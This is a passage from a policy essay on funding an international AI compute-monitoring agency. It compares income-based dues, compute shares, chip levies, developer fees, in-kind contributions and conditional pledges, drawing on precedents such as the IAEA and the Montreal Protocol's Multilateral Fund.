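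The main danger is that whoever pays the inspectors will influence them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the White House accord, under which each AI company works with its own auditor.

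Under one proposal, the law would require companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would choose the evaluator for each job. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, and would earn nothing extra for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use.

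Some industries already help fund their own oversight. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have helped pay for the US government's review of their products since 1992. The drug fees show that pooling the money doesn't remove all of the industry's influence. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it will review new drugs. A compute agency that bargained with developers over fees might come under similar pressure to inspect quickly. Setting the fees for ten years, with automatic increases, would give developers fewer chances to bargain.

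### Staff and equipment instead of money

States can also lend inspectors or donate equipment. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* says the agency increasingly depends on voluntary funding and in-kind gifts to improve its methods and instruments. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, put the regular budget at only 57% of the money the agency expected for 2024 and 2025. For AI, IFP has proposed that companies contribute hardware to a consortium developing verification tools.

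Contributions in kind suit a government whose legislature dislikes paying international bodies but will support domestic manufacturers. However, the government will tend to give what it has to spare and overstate its value. For example, it might claim $40 million of credit for a thousand chips that it could no longer sell at that price.

Rivals will also question whether donated equipment has been tampered with and whether staff on loan still work for their own governments. After the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, the UN created a new inspectorate that employed its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments. A compute agency could accept chips from both the United States and China, re-run the same computations on both sets and compare the results, but it should probably pay its own inspectors.

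| Rule | Bill for the invented state or its companies | What it encourages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | $120 million | No reason to hide chips, but little reason to limit the agency's work | UN bodies; the MIRI draft would assess only the leading powers |
| Share of compute | $280 million | Slight under-reporting | Shipping |
| Inspected party pays | $280 million if inspections follow compute | Better records, but resistance to visits | Chemical weapons inspections |
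| Chip levy | $280 million if its companies buy 70% of new chips | Avoiding the factory count | Oil-spill compensation |
| Developer fees | Up to $400 million if it is home to every developer | Seeking lenient inspectors, unless the fund is independent | Proposed for AI evaluations in the US (Kalkar and colleagues) |
| Staff and equipment | Negotiable | Giving whatever suits the donor | The IAEA; proposed for AI research (IFP) |

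### Paying for monitoring in other countries

When everyone's safety depends on the least careful member, it can be cheaper for the other members to pay for that member's monitoring than to add inspectors at home. The best precedent is the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members of the Montreal Protocol help developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fund covers the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory, and pays for government ozone offices, new regulations, and training for technicians and customs officers.

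By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund since 1991, and it had paid out $3.90 billion, or about $110 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, which have completely phased out several groups of chemicals, including CFCs. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. The treaty's trade restrictions and cheaper substitutes also helped, but many poorer countries would probably have moved more slowly without the fund.

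The Multilateral Fund's record on monitoring is weaker. KT Press notes that reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, don't match atmospheric measurements. In July 2026 the fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve regional measurements, according to its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). A fund for AI compute would have to pay for independent checks from the beginning, because outsiders can't detect an undeclared training run by measuring the atmosphere, as they can with HFC-23 emissions.

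Donors also give less than their experts say is necessary. A technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026; EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026). The budget for the previous three years was $965 million, but about $429 million of that came from contributions due earlier and other sources (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/1*). New contributions may therefore not have fallen, but the $695 million covers at most 57% of the estimated need.

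Helping poorer countries monitor compute would cost much less than rebuilding their industries. If 30 countries each needed an office of 20 people, each paid $50,000 a year, salaries would total $30 million a year, or 7.5% of the agency's $400 million.

Paying a state that could monitor but won't is riskier, because others may neglect their duties in the hope of being paid too. The Montreal Protocol limited this problem by basing eligibility on whether a country was developing and used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals per person, not on whether it was misbehaving. A compute fund could pay for auditors and registers, but it shouldn't pay a country for each forbidden training run it stopped. When a UN climate scheme rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, some appear to have made more refrigerant so that they could destroy more HFC-23.

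Payment is also the wrong remedy when a state refuses inspectors to protect its secrets. If a state refuses because its lax rules attract business, members would have to pay it more than that business brings in, and trade penalties would probably be cheaper.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A government that is willing to pay its share but fears that others won't pay theirs can make a pledge that binds only if enough others join. Suppose ten states each value the $400 million programme at $100 million a year. None would fund it alone. If each pledges $40 million on condition that all ten do, a state that refuses stops the programme and forgoes a net gain of $60 million.

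But this lets any state block the programme, even out of stubbornness. The nuclear test-ban treaty, opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force because it needs ratification by all 44 countries it names, and some have not ratified it. If pledges became binding once eight of the ten states had signed, and the signatories split the cost, each would pay $50 million and have a net gain of $50 million. No state could block the programme alone. However, two states could stay out and each receive $100 million of protection without paying, so every state would prefer to be one of those two.

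For AI, a condition based only on compute could leave out China. By Epoch AI's estimates, other countries hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, so they could meet an 80% requirement without China. The condition could instead require both the United States and China to sign, and the signatories together to hold at least 90% of the world's compute. Each of the two would then have a veto, but neither is likely to accept monitoring without the other. Other countries could block the agreement only if a group holding more than 10% of the world's compute stayed out.

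Conditions also need to be precise. The EU once offered to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It then had to judge what was comparable, decided that the others hadn't done enough, and kept its target at 20%. A condition such as "Signatories that together hold 90% of compute, including the United States and China, have paid their first year's dues" would leave less to argue about.

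Members can fail to pay even a binding pledge in its third year. They could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance. Meta did something similar when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta couldn't take the money back if it disliked a ruling, although the board depends on Meta to add more money to the trust.

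### Who decides, and who should pay

Charging the AI powers more also gives them more control over the agency. If the hypothetical state withheld its dues, the agency would lose 30% of its budget under the income rule and 70% under the compute rule. The IAEA's largest contributor owes only about a quarter of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann already worry about donors' influence there. Under the MIRI draft, the two powers would pay for everything and adopt the budget by consensus, so either could freeze it.

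A ceiling on contributions would make the agency less dependent on one member, but the other members would have to pay more. With the UN's 22% ceiling, the invented state's bill under the compute rule would fall from $280 million to $88 million. The other members, with 30% of the chips, would have to cover the remaining $312 million. A levy that chipmakers paid directly to the agency would avoid this trade-off, unless a government ordered its companies to stop paying.

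Members can also separate payment from votes. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and if the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of both groups. All the treaty's members, including recipients, set the fund's total budget every three years. The United States would be less likely to accept an equal vote on who inspects its data centres than on grants for refrigerators.

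Blomquist and colleagues' objection about accountability also applies to the budget. States without frontier AI may ask why they should pay anything for risks that American and Chinese companies create. Under the income rule, the members with 30% of the chips would pay 70% of the cost. The usual reply is that every country benefits from safety, but that only gives these states a reason to want monitoring, not a reason they should pay for it. It might be fairer to charge developers or chip buyers for inspections, and to use income-based dues for the smaller cost of running the organisation.

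Another reply is to offer these states something in return, such as a share of AI's benefits, which Belfield wants his proposed agency to spread. But an agency with a modest budget couldn't offer much computing by itself. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, $20 million would rent about 1,100 chips for a year, or 11 for each of a hundred countries. If the AI powers instead set aside 0.1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips, each country could use 200.

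Sharing AI has its own risks because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, work on safety can't always be separated from work on capabilities. Providing access to finished models on monitored servers would be safer than handing over chips or the models themselves, but that access would also be easier to withdraw. After the United States suddenly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026, a government might want access guaranteed for several years before it agreed to pay dues and admit inspectors.
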